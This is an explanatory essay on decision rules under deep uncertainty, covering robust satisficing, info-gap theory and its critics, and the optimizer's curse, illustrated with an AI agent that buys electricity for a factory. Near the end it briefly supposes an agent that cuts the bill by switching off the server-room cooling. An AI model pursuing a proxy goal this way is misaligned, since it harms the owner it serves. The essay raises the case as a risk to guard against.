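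To build the ensemble of futures, Robalino and Lempert set a plausible range for each of the model's more than 40 parameters, many of them very uncertain, and searched for combinations that fit what was known. A combination had to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995, and it could not let a new technology grow from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years, which would be faster than any energy technology in the historical record. The search produced 1,611 combinations, in which annual carbon emissions later in the century ranged from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion.

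There are too many futures (1,611) to examine one by one, so the analyst looks for the few uncertainties that matter most to the decision. Later studies in this tradition use scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches the simulation results for a simple description of the conditions under which a strategy fails. Robalino and Lempert used a statistical regression for a similar purpose, predicting whether low-emission technology would have more than 20% of the market in 2045. From this they identified four important parameters: how fast the technology's cost falls, how much producers learn from one another, how averse producers are to risk, and how much their preferences vary. They added a fifth for the damage from climate change, and compared the strategies across a grid of values for all five.

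They looked for policies with low regret, using world output from 1995 to 2045 as the payoff. As standard economics would predict, the tax alone had the lowest regret when producers were alike, they learned little from one another, and their costs fell little. When these effects were larger, the combined policy did better and also made output less variable. Subsidies alone were never a viable response.

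Robalino and Lempert then worked backward to find the probabilities at which a government would favor the combined policy. It would do so if it saw at least roughly a one-in-three chance that the wider benefits of early adoption were important. Checking a threshold like this is much easier than having to give exact probabilities. A minister who thinks the chance is between 40% and 80% can favor the combined policy without choosing an exact number, because the whole range is above one in three.

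Robalino and Lempert's last step was to search for counterexamples, meaning futures in which the tax alone would be the better policy. The grid had varied only five parameters and held the rest at their averages, so the conclusion might have depended on those averages. They therefore examined about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters. Apart from the counterexamples they already knew about, the only ones they found were in futures where producers learned nothing from one another, where producers learned little and had identical preferences, or where energy costs had no effect on growth. In some other futures, chance made the results too variable to tell which policy was better.

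However long it runs, a search like this can find counterexamples only among the futures that the model can represent. Robalino and Lempert say that their account of learning, in which producers question others at random, is almost certainly a poor picture of real networks, and that they could not tie it to data.

### Rules that listen only to extreme estimates

An agent with a set of priors doesn't have to use robust satisficing, but Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the worry about best guesses also counts against several of the alternatives. The Liberal rule permits any option that has the highest expected utility on at least one prior in the set. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that it would probably permit all three climate policies, although Robalino and Lempert's results suggest that it would rule out subsidies alone. A single prior can make an option permissible under this rule even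 if the option does terribly on all the others. The Conservative rule permits only options that are best on every prior, so a single prior can rule an option out, and often the rule permits no option at all.

Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion, applied to expected payoffs, look only at the ends of the range. Suppose five market models, ordered from most optimistic to most pessimistic, each give the factory's agent a prior, and two new contracts have these expected payoffs:

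| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract E | 80 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Contract F | 80 | 30 | 25 | 22 | 21 |

The contracts have the same maximum, and F's minimum is higher by 1. Both rules therefore favor F (unless the minimum has no weight in the Hurwicz criterion), even though E is far better on three of the five models and just as good on another. If the threshold is 50, E meets it on four models and F on only one, so a robust satisficer chooses E.

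The example makes robust satisficing look better than it otherwise might, because E is only slightly worse than F on the fifth model. Counting priors ignores the size of losses, just as counting scenarios does, so the agent would choose E even if E's figure on that model were −2,000. This is awkward for a method whose main appeal is protection against plans that turn out disastrously on some estimates. The method gives that protection most directly when the threshold separates disastrous outcomes from tolerable ones. If "good enough" means "does not bankrupt the factory", the agent picks the contract that avoids bankruptcy on the most models.

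### Does counting bring the probabilities back?

The objection to extreme priors depends on the claim that more priors favor E than F. This seems easy to check with five models, though counting them assumes that they should have equal weight. With a continuous range of priors, the agent needs a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each part of the range.

The choice of measure can make a large difference. In the factory's original problem, option A is good enough until the probability of a severe shortage reaches about 12.7%. The probabilities below that point make up 61% of the range from 1% to 20% when measured in percentage points, but 85% on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 10% to 20%. Neither scale is obviously right.

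Worse, a measure that adds up to 100% looks like a probability distribution, which the agent was supposed to lack. The equivalence that Rosenhead and colleagues noted in 1972 makes the connection exact. In the factory's table, with a threshold of 50, equal probabilities and a utility of 1 for meeting the threshold and 0 for missing it give A an expected utility of 0.5, B 0.75 and C 0. These figures are the shares of scenarios in which each option is good enough.

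For sets of priors, a further argument comes from Savage. Suppose the agent's measure represents how probable it thinks each prior is to be the correct one. If it learned that a particular prior was correct, it would adopt that prior's probabilities. Its present probability for any event must then be the average over the priors,

P(event) = w₁p₁(event) + w₂p₂(event) + … + wₙpₙ(event),

where the w's are the weights. The set has collapsed into a single distribution. If the factory's agent weights the range from 1% to 20% evenly, its probability of a severe shortage is 10.5%. It can then calculate that A is worth 56.5 and B 59.8, and it has no obvious reason not to maximize expected value like everyone else.

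Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a probability measure applies to a sample space, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, but a set of priors need not contain exactly one correct prior. They draw on the philosopher James Joyce's view that incomplete or ambiguous evidence calls for equally imprecise opinions. On this view, the set as a whole represents those opinions, and no single member is correct. A measure over the set would then describe how widely the members agree, just as a vote count describes agreement on a committee without giving the probability that each member is right.

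They are not sure how persuasive this is, and it fits badly with how many advocates of the method talk. Those advocates often say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that a correct distribution exists but nobody knows it. If so, the priors are rival candidates after all, and Savage's argument applies.

The reply fails when the agent counts scenarios, which is the more common form of the method. Exactly one of the factory's four scenarios will happen, so they do form a sample space. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that the charge of relying on hidden probabilities is harder to answer in this case.

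Schwartz and colleagues defend robust satisficing differently, using the example of a student interested in field biology who is choosing between Brown and Swarthmore. If Brown has three suitable biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them before she regrets her choice. If Brown is also strong in other subjects she might take up, her interests can change more before it stops suiting her. She can see that Brown is more robust without estimating how likely anyone is to leave or how likely her interests are to change.

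This works because Brown is acceptable in every situation where Swarthmore is, and in others besides. B beats A at a threshold of 50 for the same reason. But if Swarthmore had more biologists and Brown offered more alternatives, Swarthmore would be the safer choice if biologists left, and Brown would be safer if the student's interests changed. The student could not say which range was wider without deciding how much each kind of change should count. Ben-Haim's info-gap theory provides a way to compare them, based on how far conditions can move from a best estimate, but this measure has its own difficulties.

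Robalino and Lempert's solution may be the most honest when neither option's range contains the other's. They reported the odds at which the choice would change and left the reader to judge those odds. This openly reintroduces probability, but requires judging only whether it is above or below a threshold. An agent acting alone could use the same method, and ask a human when its evidence did not settle whether the probability was above or below the threshold.

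### Splitting a scenario in two

The result of counting scenarios also depends on how somebody divides up the future, even if the market and the contracts stay the same. Suppose the factory's agent must choose between option A and a new contract G, which saves 20 in scenarios 1 and 2 and 60 in scenarios 3 and 4. With a threshold of 50, A is good enough in the first two and G in the last two, so they tie. Now a developer replaces "severe shortage" with "severe shortage in summer" and "severe shortage in winter", keeping the payoffs the same. G is then good enough in three scenarios out of five and wins. If the developer had split "normal year" instead, A would have won.

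An expected utility maximizer that assigns a probability to each scenario avoids this problem, because it would divide the original 5% between summer and winter. The problem returns if it has no probabilities and weights every scenario equally. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example in which one option pays 8 and 2 in two states while another pays 1 and 7. With equal weights, the first option has the higher average, 5 to 4. Splitting the second state in two changes the averages to 4 and 5, which reverses the ranking.

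Critics have treated this as a fatal flaw in assigning equal probabilities. Gustafsson argues that the objection proves too much, because every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities is sensitive to splitting. The proof starts with two options, P and Q, and two states. P pays 2 and 1, and Q pays 1 and 2. If neither state is more probable than the other, the agent should be indifferent. Now split the second state and add a third option, R:

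| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If splitting makes no difference, the agent is still indifferent between P and Q. It should also be indifferent between Q and R, because they differ only in which of two states has the lower payoff. By transitivity, it must be indifferent between P and R, provided that adding an option never changes how the agent ranks the others. But R is at least as good as P in every state and better in state 2a, so the agent should prefer R. We must reject one of the assumptions, and Gustafsson thinks it should be the assumption that splitting makes no difference.

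Maximin avoids the sensitivity but treats P and R as equally good. The result therefore supports robust satisficing only against rivals that also use no probabilities. An agent with defensible probabilities can split scenarios as finely as it likes without changing its choice.

Gustafsson considers a principled way to divide up the future: treat two states as distinct only if some possible option has relevantly different outcomes in them. Because almost any detail could matter to some conceivable option, this would probably produce a huge number of states. Developers will usually have to pick a division themselves and test whether the agent would make the same choice under other reasonable divisions.

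### Why settle for good enough?

An agent could be robust without satisficing. In 1966 the management scientist Martin Starr proposed the domain criterion, under which an agent chooses the option that is best on the largest share of priors. Researchers at RAND cite this criterion as an inspiration, so they should explain why they replaced "best" with "good enough".

Mogensen and Thorstad draw an argument for robust satisficing from the theory of voting. If each prior is a voter, the domain criterion works like plurality voting, in which each voter names one favorite. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each voter approves every acceptable candidate. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer the tax alone. The combined policy wins under plurality voting. If somebody then divides it into a version with generous subsidies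 and a version with modest ones, and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most voters who accept one version will accept the other, so dividing the policy does little harm to its chances.

Vote-splitting matters more for decision rules than for elections. Parties can withdraw a candidate to avoid splitting the vote, but there is no such coordination among priors. An analyst can also divide a policy into any number of variants, and the policy should not lose merely because she described it in more detail.

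Approval voting offers this protection only if an option's acceptability does not depend on which other options are available. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold to the usual regret threshold. Suppose the factory's agent accepts an option in a scenario if its regret is at most 40. Of the original three options, B is acceptable in all four scenarios, A in three and C in two, so the agent chooses B. Now a supplier offers contract H, which saves 110 in a normal year, 130 in a severe shortage and nothing otherwise.

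| Option | Acceptable before H: regret at most 40 | Acceptable after H: regret at most 40 | Payoff of at least 50, before and after H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| H | not available | 2 | 2 |

Adding H raises the best available payoff in two scenarios, which pushes B's regret above 40 in both. The agent then switches from B to A, which loses 200 in a severe shortage, because of a contract it doesn't choose. With a fixed threshold of 50, it keeps B. The switch violates a condition known as Sen's alpha, after the economist Amartya Sen, which requires that an option chosen from a larger menu still be chosen when other options are removed.

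RAND researchers defend using regret to compare options by arguing that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight than keeping irrelevant options from affecting the choice, and add that a fixed threshold suits catastrophic risks better. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. However, when no option meets the threshold in a scenario, as in this one, that scenario has no influence on the choice, even if one option would save many more lives than another.

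The voting argument is also weaker than it may seem, because approval voting may be better than plurality voting without being the best method available. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the most serious obstacle to justifying a threshold. One alternative is to add up each option's expected payoffs under all the priors. This also resists vote-splitting, because each option's total doesn't depend on the other options. But if the priors count equally, it ranks options exactly as maximizing expected value under the average of the priors would. The case for a threshold must therefore rest on something else, such as a loan payment the factory has to meet, or a reason to stop one prior with enormous payoffs from outweighing all the rest.

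### When an AI agent builds the scenarios

Satisficing can make sense even for an agent with ample computing power. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, a philosophical paper on how organizations decide, lists three standard defenses of simple rules for individuals: they save effort, people cannot carry out more complex calculations, and simple rules sometimes predict better because they are less likely to mistake noise for a pattern. The first two matter much less for an AI agent that can run millions of simulations. The third still applies, since a complex model can fit past electricity prices almost perfectly and predict next year's badly.

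Schwartz and colleagues base their case on missing information. They argue that no amount of processing power will produce probabilities that the evidence does not support, whereas Simon thought that an ideal chooser with unlimited capacity should maximize. If Schwartz and colleagues are right, a powerful AI agent has the same reason to satisfice as a person does.

But computing power can help an agent find evidence, and so change which cases count as deeply uncertain. Schwartz and colleagues accept that some probability estimates are better founded than others. A child's estimate that the Yankees have a 25% chance of winning the World Series is less reliable than the same estimate from someone who has studied baseball statistics for years. If an AI forecaster's 5% predictions come true about 5% of the time, there is some reason to trust its next one, at least on similar questions. Developers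 should therefore not assume that the agent will also fail at problems human forecasters can't solve, or that its confident estimates are more reliable than theirs.

Running more simulations will not solve the problem of choosing a measure. If the factory's agent draws a million priors evenly from the range between 1% and 20%, it will estimate the share on which A is good enough at 61%, accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Drawing them evenly on the logarithmic scale will give 85%, with similar precision. The procedure that generates the scenarios acts as a probability distribution, and people may not notice that it does. The 1,611 combinations in Robalino and Lempert's study came from a search for futures that fitted the data, so the share of them favoring a policy would not have been a meaningful measure of its robustness.

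An agent that writes scenarios in words could make this worse. It might produce 40 versions of a familiar fuel crisis and one of an unfamiliar cyberattack, and a simple count would give the fuel crisis 40 times the weight. Anyone able to add scenarios could exploit this. Developers can reduce the risk by fixing the scenarios and the measure before the agent sees its options. They can also have the agent repeat the comparison with similar scenarios merged. If the choice changes, the agent could report the disagreement instead of acting on the count.

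The argument about vote-splitting, however, becomes stronger for an AI agent, because it may generate its own options as well as its scenarios. It could easily produce a thousand slight variations on contract B. Under the domain criterion, these would split the support among themselves, and a single risky alternative might win. Under a regret threshold, one unusual variant could change which of the others were acceptable. A fixed threshold avoids both problems, so an agent that invents its own plans especially needs one.

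Other agents create uncertainty that simulation may not remove. Schwartz and colleagues note that an agent often has no relevant history for estimating how rivals will respond to its move. If the factory's competitors also use AI agents, and developers update those agents every few months, their past behavior may be a poor predictor of their responses. The factory's agent could simulate many possible responses and look for a contract that is acceptable across them, but it would still have to decide which responses to include.

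Developers of a purchasing agent may be able to test robust satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has a long-run record of how well the rule works for century-long policies, so support for it there has to come mainly from intuitions about rational choice. A purchasing agent produces results every year, and its developers can compare decision rules on old market data before they deploy it. These tests are most informative when the future resembles the past, which is also when the agent is most likely to have usable probabilities.

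## Info-gap theory and its critics

To count the scenarios or priors on which an option is acceptable, an agent needs to know how much weight to give each part of the range. In info-gap theory, the agent instead starts from a best estimate and measures how far off it could be before an option stops being good enough. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel who co-wrote *What Makes a Good Decision?*, presented the theory in books published in 2001 and 2006 as a tool for severe uncertainty. Its most persistent critic is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Sniedovich (2022) dates the first written objections to 2006, and the two sides still disagree.

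### The largest error an option can stand

An info-gap analysis has three parts: a best estimate ũ of an uncertain quantity u, a family of nested sets of possible values around it, and a required payoff r. The set U(α, ũ) contains every value of u within α of the estimate, so it contains only ũ when α is 0 and grows as α increases. The agent does not have to know how far the estimate is from the true value. Ben-Haim (2010) stresses that the sets usually grow without limit, stopping only where a quantity has a natural boundary, as a probability does at 1.

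If R(q, u) is the payoff of option q when the true value is u, the robustness of q is

α̂(q, r) = max { α ≥ 0 : R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α, ũ) }.

In info-gap theory, an option's robustness is the largest error radius at which its worst payoff still meets the requirement. The agent chooses the most robust option.

Suppose the factory can move u percent of its electricity use to off-peak hours, and the agent's best estimate of u is 10. Two new contracts reward off-peak use. X saves 10u − 40 thousand dollars and Y saves 4u + 10 thousand, so at the best estimate X saves 60 and Y saves 50. If the factory needs to save 40, X is good enough as long as u is at least 8, so it tolerates an error of 2 in the estimate. Y is good enough down to 7.5 and tolerates an error of 2.5. The agent therefore signs Y, although X saves more at the best estimate.

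If both contracts meet a requirement r at the estimate, X tolerates an error of (60 − r)/10 and Y an error of (50 − r)/4. Y tolerates the larger error when r is below about 43.3, and X does when r is above that.

| Required saving | Error X tolerates | Error Y tolerates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 5 | Y |
| 40 | 2 | 2.5 | Y |
| 46 | 1.4 | 1 | X |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | X |
| 60 | 0 | fails even at the estimate | X |

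The last two rows illustrate that, in general, if an agent demands exactly what an option promises at the best estimate, the slightest unfavorable error leads to failure. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls the flip a preference reversal and thinks a sensible agent should behave this way. For instance, whether to adopt a promising but poorly understood technology should depend on whether the familiar one is good enough.

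Ben-Haim also defines a counterpart to robustness called opportuneness, the smallest error that would make a windfall possible. For a saving of 80, u would have to be 2 above the estimate under X and 7.5 above it under Y, so X is more opportune. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options.

### Is it maximin under another name?

Ben-Haim's 2006 book describes info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that info-gap theory is a special case of maximin. The proof treats the choice as a game in which the agent names an option and a radius, and then an imaginary opponent picks any value of u within that radius. The agent scores the radius if the payoff meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't.

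With a requirement of 40, an agent that names Y and 2.5 scores 2.5, because Y saves at least 40 for every u between 7.5 and 12.5. If it names Y and 3, it scores 0, because the opponent picks u = 7, where Y saves only 38. The best score it can guarantee with X is 2. An agent that plays this game by maximin therefore names Y and 2.5, and in general it picks whichever option info-gap theory ranks first.

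Ben-Haim replies that the two rules can lead to different choices. A maximin analyst first has to decide how far u could be from the estimate. If the largest possible error is 3, the worst case is a u of 7, where X saves 30 and Y saves 38, so the analyst chooses Y. If the factory needs to save 46, neither contract can guarantee that. But X still saves 46 if the estimate is off by up to 1.4, and Y only if it is off by up to 1, so the robust satisficer chooses X. Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as a maximin agent with a suitable belief about the largest possible error. But he argues that the agent itself cannot adjust its beliefs just to make the worst case acceptable.

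In *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model* (2008), Sniedovich replies that maximin does not require the analyst to fix the largest error in advance. He writes that comparing info-gap theory only with versions that do fix it is like searching downtown Melbourne to prove that Australia has no kangaroos.

Sniedovich is right about the mathematics. Ben-Haim's example shows that info-gap theory differs from one maximin model, but the proof requires only that some maximin model match it. The theory is therefore less novel than Ben-Haim's book suggests, but that does not make it a bad rule. Sniedovich says explicitly that the flaw is not the use of maximin, which is widely used in robust optimization, an established field of applied mathematics. The equivalence is also useful, as Ben-Haim accepts, because analysts can often use maximin algorithms to compute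 info-gap robustness.

### Beyond the first failure

Sniedovich's more damaging charge starts from a second equivalence. The stability radius, a concept from the early 1960s, is the distance from a system's normal operating point to the nearest point at which it becomes unstable. Engineers use it to check, for example, whether a controller will still work if a component differs slightly from its specification. X's tolerance of 2 is a stability radius because it is the distance from the estimate of 10 to the nearest failure, at 8.

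A stability radius measures local robustness, meaning robustness to small departures from a given point. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, argues that such a measure is unsuitable when the range of possibilities is vast, the estimate is poor and the analyst has no view about which values are more likely. His 2007 paper proves that the size of the full range doesn't affect the result once the range extends past the first failure. For example, Y's tolerance is 2.5 whether u could be anything from 5 to 20 or from 0 to 100, so an agent that knows a lot about u would get the same answer as one that knows almost nothing.

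An agent has reason to give values near the estimate priority over distant ones only if the estimate is good enough, and in that case the uncertainty is not severe.

A third contract, Z, saves 90 for every u from 0 to 100, except between 8.5 and 9, where a quirk in the billing formula cuts the saving to 39.

| Contract | Saving at the estimate | Error tolerated at a requirement of 40 | Share of the range from 0 to 100 where it saves at least 40 | Worst saving on that range |
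|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 2 | 92% | −40 |
| Y | 50 | 2.5 | 92.5% | 10 |
| Z | 90 | 1 | 99.5% | 39 |

Z ranks last because its nearest failure is only 1 away from the estimate, even though it fails on just half a percent of the range and falls short there by only $1,000. The info-gap agent stops at the first failure, so it ignores the 90 that Z saves at values of u below 8.5, where X and Y soon become unacceptable. Repeating the analysis from another estimate may not help, because Z comes last at every estimate above 9. At an estimate of 30, for example, the tolerances are 22 for X, 22.5 for Y and 21 for Z. Sniedovich gives a more extreme case in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), where the option that info-gap theory ranks as more robust fails over most of the range and the other option succeeds over most of it.

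In a 2012 paper, Ben-Haim replies directly to *Fooled by Local Robustness*. He argues that starting from the agent's model does not make the analysis local. The agent can be confident in an option over a wide range of errors if the option's tolerance is large, but should be confident only near the estimate if it is small. He had also argued in earlier replies that nobody is assuming the estimate is correct, since the purpose of the analysis is to find out how wrong it can be.

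This argument supports the tolerance figure but does little to justify ranking Y above Z. Y does save at least 40 for every u between 7.5 and 12.5, however the agent arrived at its estimate. But Z's tolerance of 1 shows only where the guarantee ends. The ranking wrongly treats that limit as evidence that Z does badly beyond it.

Info-gap analysts plot each option's tolerance against the required payoff, which would expose the problem in this case. If the requirement falls from 40 to 39, Z becomes acceptable across the whole range. It ranks last only for requirements above 39 and below 46. A person looking at the plot would notice the jump and ask what caused it, but an agent given a single requirement of 40 would not see the jump. The plot would help less if Z lost 500 between 8.5 and 9, because Z would then rank last at every requirement from just above −500 up to 46.

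### When robustness tracks the chance of success

Ben-Haim has a stronger argument for the ranking. He proves that, under certain conditions, any change that makes a decision more robust also makes an acceptable outcome at least as likely. The agent can then choose the option most likely to succeed without knowing any probabilities. The simplest case is a choice between an uncertain new technology and a familiar one whose payoff is certain. If the familiar one's payoff meets the requirement, it is sure to succeed, so the new one cannot be more likely to. If it doesn't, the familiar one is sure to fail, so the new one is at least as likely to succeed.

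Contracts X and Y also fit the argument. At a requirement of 40, Y meets the requirement whenever X does, and also when u is between 7.5 and 8, so Y is at least as likely as X to succeed under every probability distribution. At a requirement of 46, X needs a u of at least 8.6 and Y needs at least 9, so X is the better choice. Even a poor estimate of u leaves these rankings unchanged, provided both contracts meet the requirement at that estimate.

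In both cases, though, one contract is acceptable everywhere the other is, so the agent could rank them without info-gap theory, as the student did with Brown and Swarthmore. The argument doesn't hold for Y and Z, because Z fails between 8.5 and 9 while Y fails below 7.5. Suppose u follows a normal distribution centered on 10. If its standard deviation is 1, the chance of missing a saving of 40 is about 2% for X, 0.6% for Y and 9% for Z, so the info-gap ranking is correct. If the standard deviation is 5, the chances are roughly 33%, 30% and 4%, so Z is by far the least likely to miss it. Z becomes a better choice than Y when the standard deviation reaches about 1.8.

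The theory therefore ranks Z correctly only when the estimate is good, which supports Sniedovich's side of the dilemma. Ben-Haim himself says that robustness tracks the probability of success in many situations but not all. He also cites evidence that foraging animals and investors behave like info-gap satisficers, in environments where competition would eliminate those who choose badly. But foragers and investors get frequent feedback, so their estimates may be much better than any an agent could make for a market that has just changed.

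### Which estimate, and which distance?

Info-gap theory became popular with ecologists, who often have to manage species they know little about. *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviewed its use in ecology and identified four concerns: its sensitivity to the initial estimate, its local nature, the arbitrary choice of error model, and the ad hoc way users bring in ideas of plausibility.

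Sniedovich's 2007 paper illustrates how sensitive the most robust decision is to the best estimates, using an investor who divides a budget between two assets and needs a return of at least 10 per unit invested. If the best estimates of the two returns are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% of the money in the first asset. That share falls to 20% if the estimates are 12 and 18, and rises to 80% if they are 18 and 12. Ben-Haim accepts that changing the best estimate usually changes the decision.

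Expected value maximization has the same weakness, as the factory's 5% probability of a severe shortage showed. But a maximizer can take a weighted average of two credible experts' estimates. An info-gap agent has no weights, as Hayes pointed out in a 2011 report that Sniedovich quotes in *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*. If the experts' estimates lead to different choices, Hayes wrote, info-gap theory may not be able to identify the best course of action. The theory can still show that the agent knows too little to decide reliably, but only if somebody tests more than one estimate.

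The choice of error model is a separate problem, because the agent can measure how far u is from the estimate in more than one way. Suppose contract W rewards steady use and saves 163 − 10u, so it meets a requirement of 40 as long as u is at most 12.3. Measured in percentage points, W is more robust than X, because it tolerates an error of 2.3 and X tolerates only 2. If the agent measures errors as ratios, so that doubling the estimate is as large an error as halving it, X is more robust, because it tolerates an error by a factor of 1.25 (from 10 down to 8) and W tolerates only a factor of 1.23.

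When several quantities are uncertain, the agent must also decide what size of error in one is equivalent to a given error in another. Sniedovich's investor treats errors in the two returns alike. If errors in the second return could be twice as large, the most robust plan for estimated returns of 16 and 14 would be to put 86% of the money in the first asset instead of 60%.

Ben-Haim presents the wide choice of error models as a strength, because an analyst can fit the model to what is known. This is reasonable when the analyst has relevant knowledge, such as records showing that one return varies twice as much as the other. Under severe uncertainty, there may be no such knowledge. The problem does not arise for X and Y because they fail on the same side of the estimate, so any sensible scale puts 7.5 further from 10 than 8 is.

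The concern about plausibility follows from the others. Ben-Haim insists that an info-gap model contains no information about which values are likelier, and that it assumes even less than a uniform distribution does, yet he also says that the agent must judge whether a given tolerance is large enough. It is hard to see how anyone could judge that an error of 2.5 is large without some idea of how likely such errors are. In his 2011 report, Hayes remarks that analysts who chose the theory to avoid specifying probabilities may be disappointed to find that they have to specify plausibility. In a passage that Sniedovich reproduces in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Hayes and colleagues call the use of plausibility "incompatible with the theory's core premise". That is too strong if the theory is meant only to find the tolerance, with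 somebody who has relevant experience judging whether it is large enough, but it is fair if the theory is supposed to make the decision by itself, as it would inside an autonomous agent.

### When the estimate comes from a learned model

Many AI agents plan with a world model, which they learn from data and use to predict what will follow from each action. This model can serve as the best estimate. *Robust Satisficing Decision Making for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Complex Missions* applies info-gap theory to a drone in this way. The uncertain quantities are the probabilities that each action leads to each possible next situation, and the planner measures an error as a fraction of the estimated probability.

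How the planner measures error in its probability estimates matters a great deal. The drone's scale divides each error by the estimate, so an estimate of 50% when the true probability is 60% is an error of 0.2, while an estimate of 1% when the true probability is 10% is an error of 9. If the estimate is zero, the planner never considers a higher probability, however large an error it allows for. It therefore treats its estimates of rare events as its most accurate, although the data used to train a model usually contain the fewest examples of those events. Measuring errors in percentage points would avoid this, but it would treat a change from 0% to 1% as no more important than one from 50% to 51%.

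Distance between neural networks' parameters is a poor measure of how much their predictions differ. Two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions, and a small change in one network's parameters can greatly alter its predictions. Developers should instead measure errors in the predictions that affect the decision.

The criticism that info-gap analysis looks only near the initial estimate also applies to AI agents, and may be more serious for a learned model than for an ecologist's. A learned model can be accurate in situations like its training data and badly wrong elsewhere, so its errors in a new market may far exceed any tolerance the agent computes. Hayes and colleagues found that ecologists almost always varied their models' parameters and ignored errors in the models' structure. An AI agent would repeat this mistake if it varied the parameters of a market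 model that had no representation of a new regulation, because changing the parameters would not add one. Training several models and repeating the analysis with each would help only to the extent that their errors differ.

World models also contain far more uncertain quantities than the factory example, which may make cases like Z common. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show that classifiers of high-dimensional data can withstand large random changes to their inputs and still fail under small changes designed to fool them. Their result concerns inputs rather than errors in a world model. But if plans behave similarly, nearly every plan will have some failure close to the estimate, and info-gap theory will rank plans by their distance from failures that might almost never occur by chance. These nearby failures matter much more when an adversary can steer the agent into them, and random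 sampling is a poor way to find them. Even in the one-dimensional example, 100 values drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 100 would miss Z's gap about 61% of the time.

Rules that search the whole space do not depend on a single estimate or neglect distant possibilities. Z ranks first both by the share of the range in which each contract is acceptable and by maximin over the whole range. But these rules require the agent to know where the range ends. If u could only be between 8 and 12, Z would fail on 12.5% of the range while X and Y never failed. The info-gap tolerances would still be 1 for Z and at least 2 for the others, and the agent could calculate them without knowing the limits. Ben-Haim emphasizes this advantage, arguing that analysts often cannot draw a meaningful line between extreme events and impossible ones. The limits are obvious for a percentage, but not for the ways a world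 model can be wrong. Counting shares also requires a measure over the range, and choosing one is arbitrary in the same way as info-gap's choice of distance.

An AI agent needs little compute to calculate both an option's tolerance and its record across a broad range. Developers can compare the tolerance with the errors the world model has made on data it was not trained on. If the model's estimates of u have been off by more than 2.5 in one month out of ten, Y's tolerance is less reassuring than it looks. When the two measures give very different results, as they do for Z, the agent can report where the option fails. The factory's owner might then ask the supplier to remove the billing quirk, which would make Z the best contract by either measure.

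## AI agents that aim for enough instead of the most

Robust satisficing and info-gap theory both assume that the payoffs measure what the factory's owner cares about. The agent may be wrong about prices, but a saving of 50 is worth 50 to the owner. Suppose instead that the agent's goal is to cut the electricity bill, and it discovers that switching off the server room's cooling saves 60 in every scenario. A robust satisficer with a threshold of 50 could choose this plan because it always meets the threshold, and the owner would lose the servers.

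Aiming for enough instead of the most guards against a wrong goal, but the agent still relies on its world model to predict which plans will reach even a modest target. Robustness across scenarios guards against errors in that model. An agent that plans for the worst plausible model can still pursue the wrong goal, however, under every model it considers.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

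Errors in an agent's estimates do more damage when it picks the option with the highest estimate. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options are each worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest averages 0.85, so an agent that picks it gets on average 0.85 less than it expected. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse.

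The optimizer's curse grows with the number of options. The highest estimate averages about 1.5 among 10 worthless options and about 3.2 among 1,000, so an AI agent that invents a thousand variations on a contract will overrate its favorite more than a manager comparing three would. Smith and Winkler (2007) report, in a correction to their original article, that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

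Their remedy is to adjust each estimate before comparing them. If the true savings from contracts of this kind average m with a standard deviation of τ, and an estimate x has an error with a standard deviation of σ, the adjusted estimate is

m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose m is 50 and τ is 10. The agent estimates an unfamiliar supplier's contract at 70, with an error of 20, and a familiar supplier's at 62, with an error of 5. The adjustment lowers the unfamiliar supplier's estimate to 54 and the familiar supplier's only to 59.6, so the agent signs with the familiar supplier. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a second paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate m and τ from the options themselves.

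Satisficing does not prevent the optimizer's curse. If an agent examines worthless options one at a time and accepts the first with an estimate above 0.5, the estimate it accepts will be too high by 1.14 on average, compared with 0.85 for the maximizer. The satisficer's error is larger because it keeps searching until an error is large enough to clear the threshold.

### When the proxy and the goal come apart

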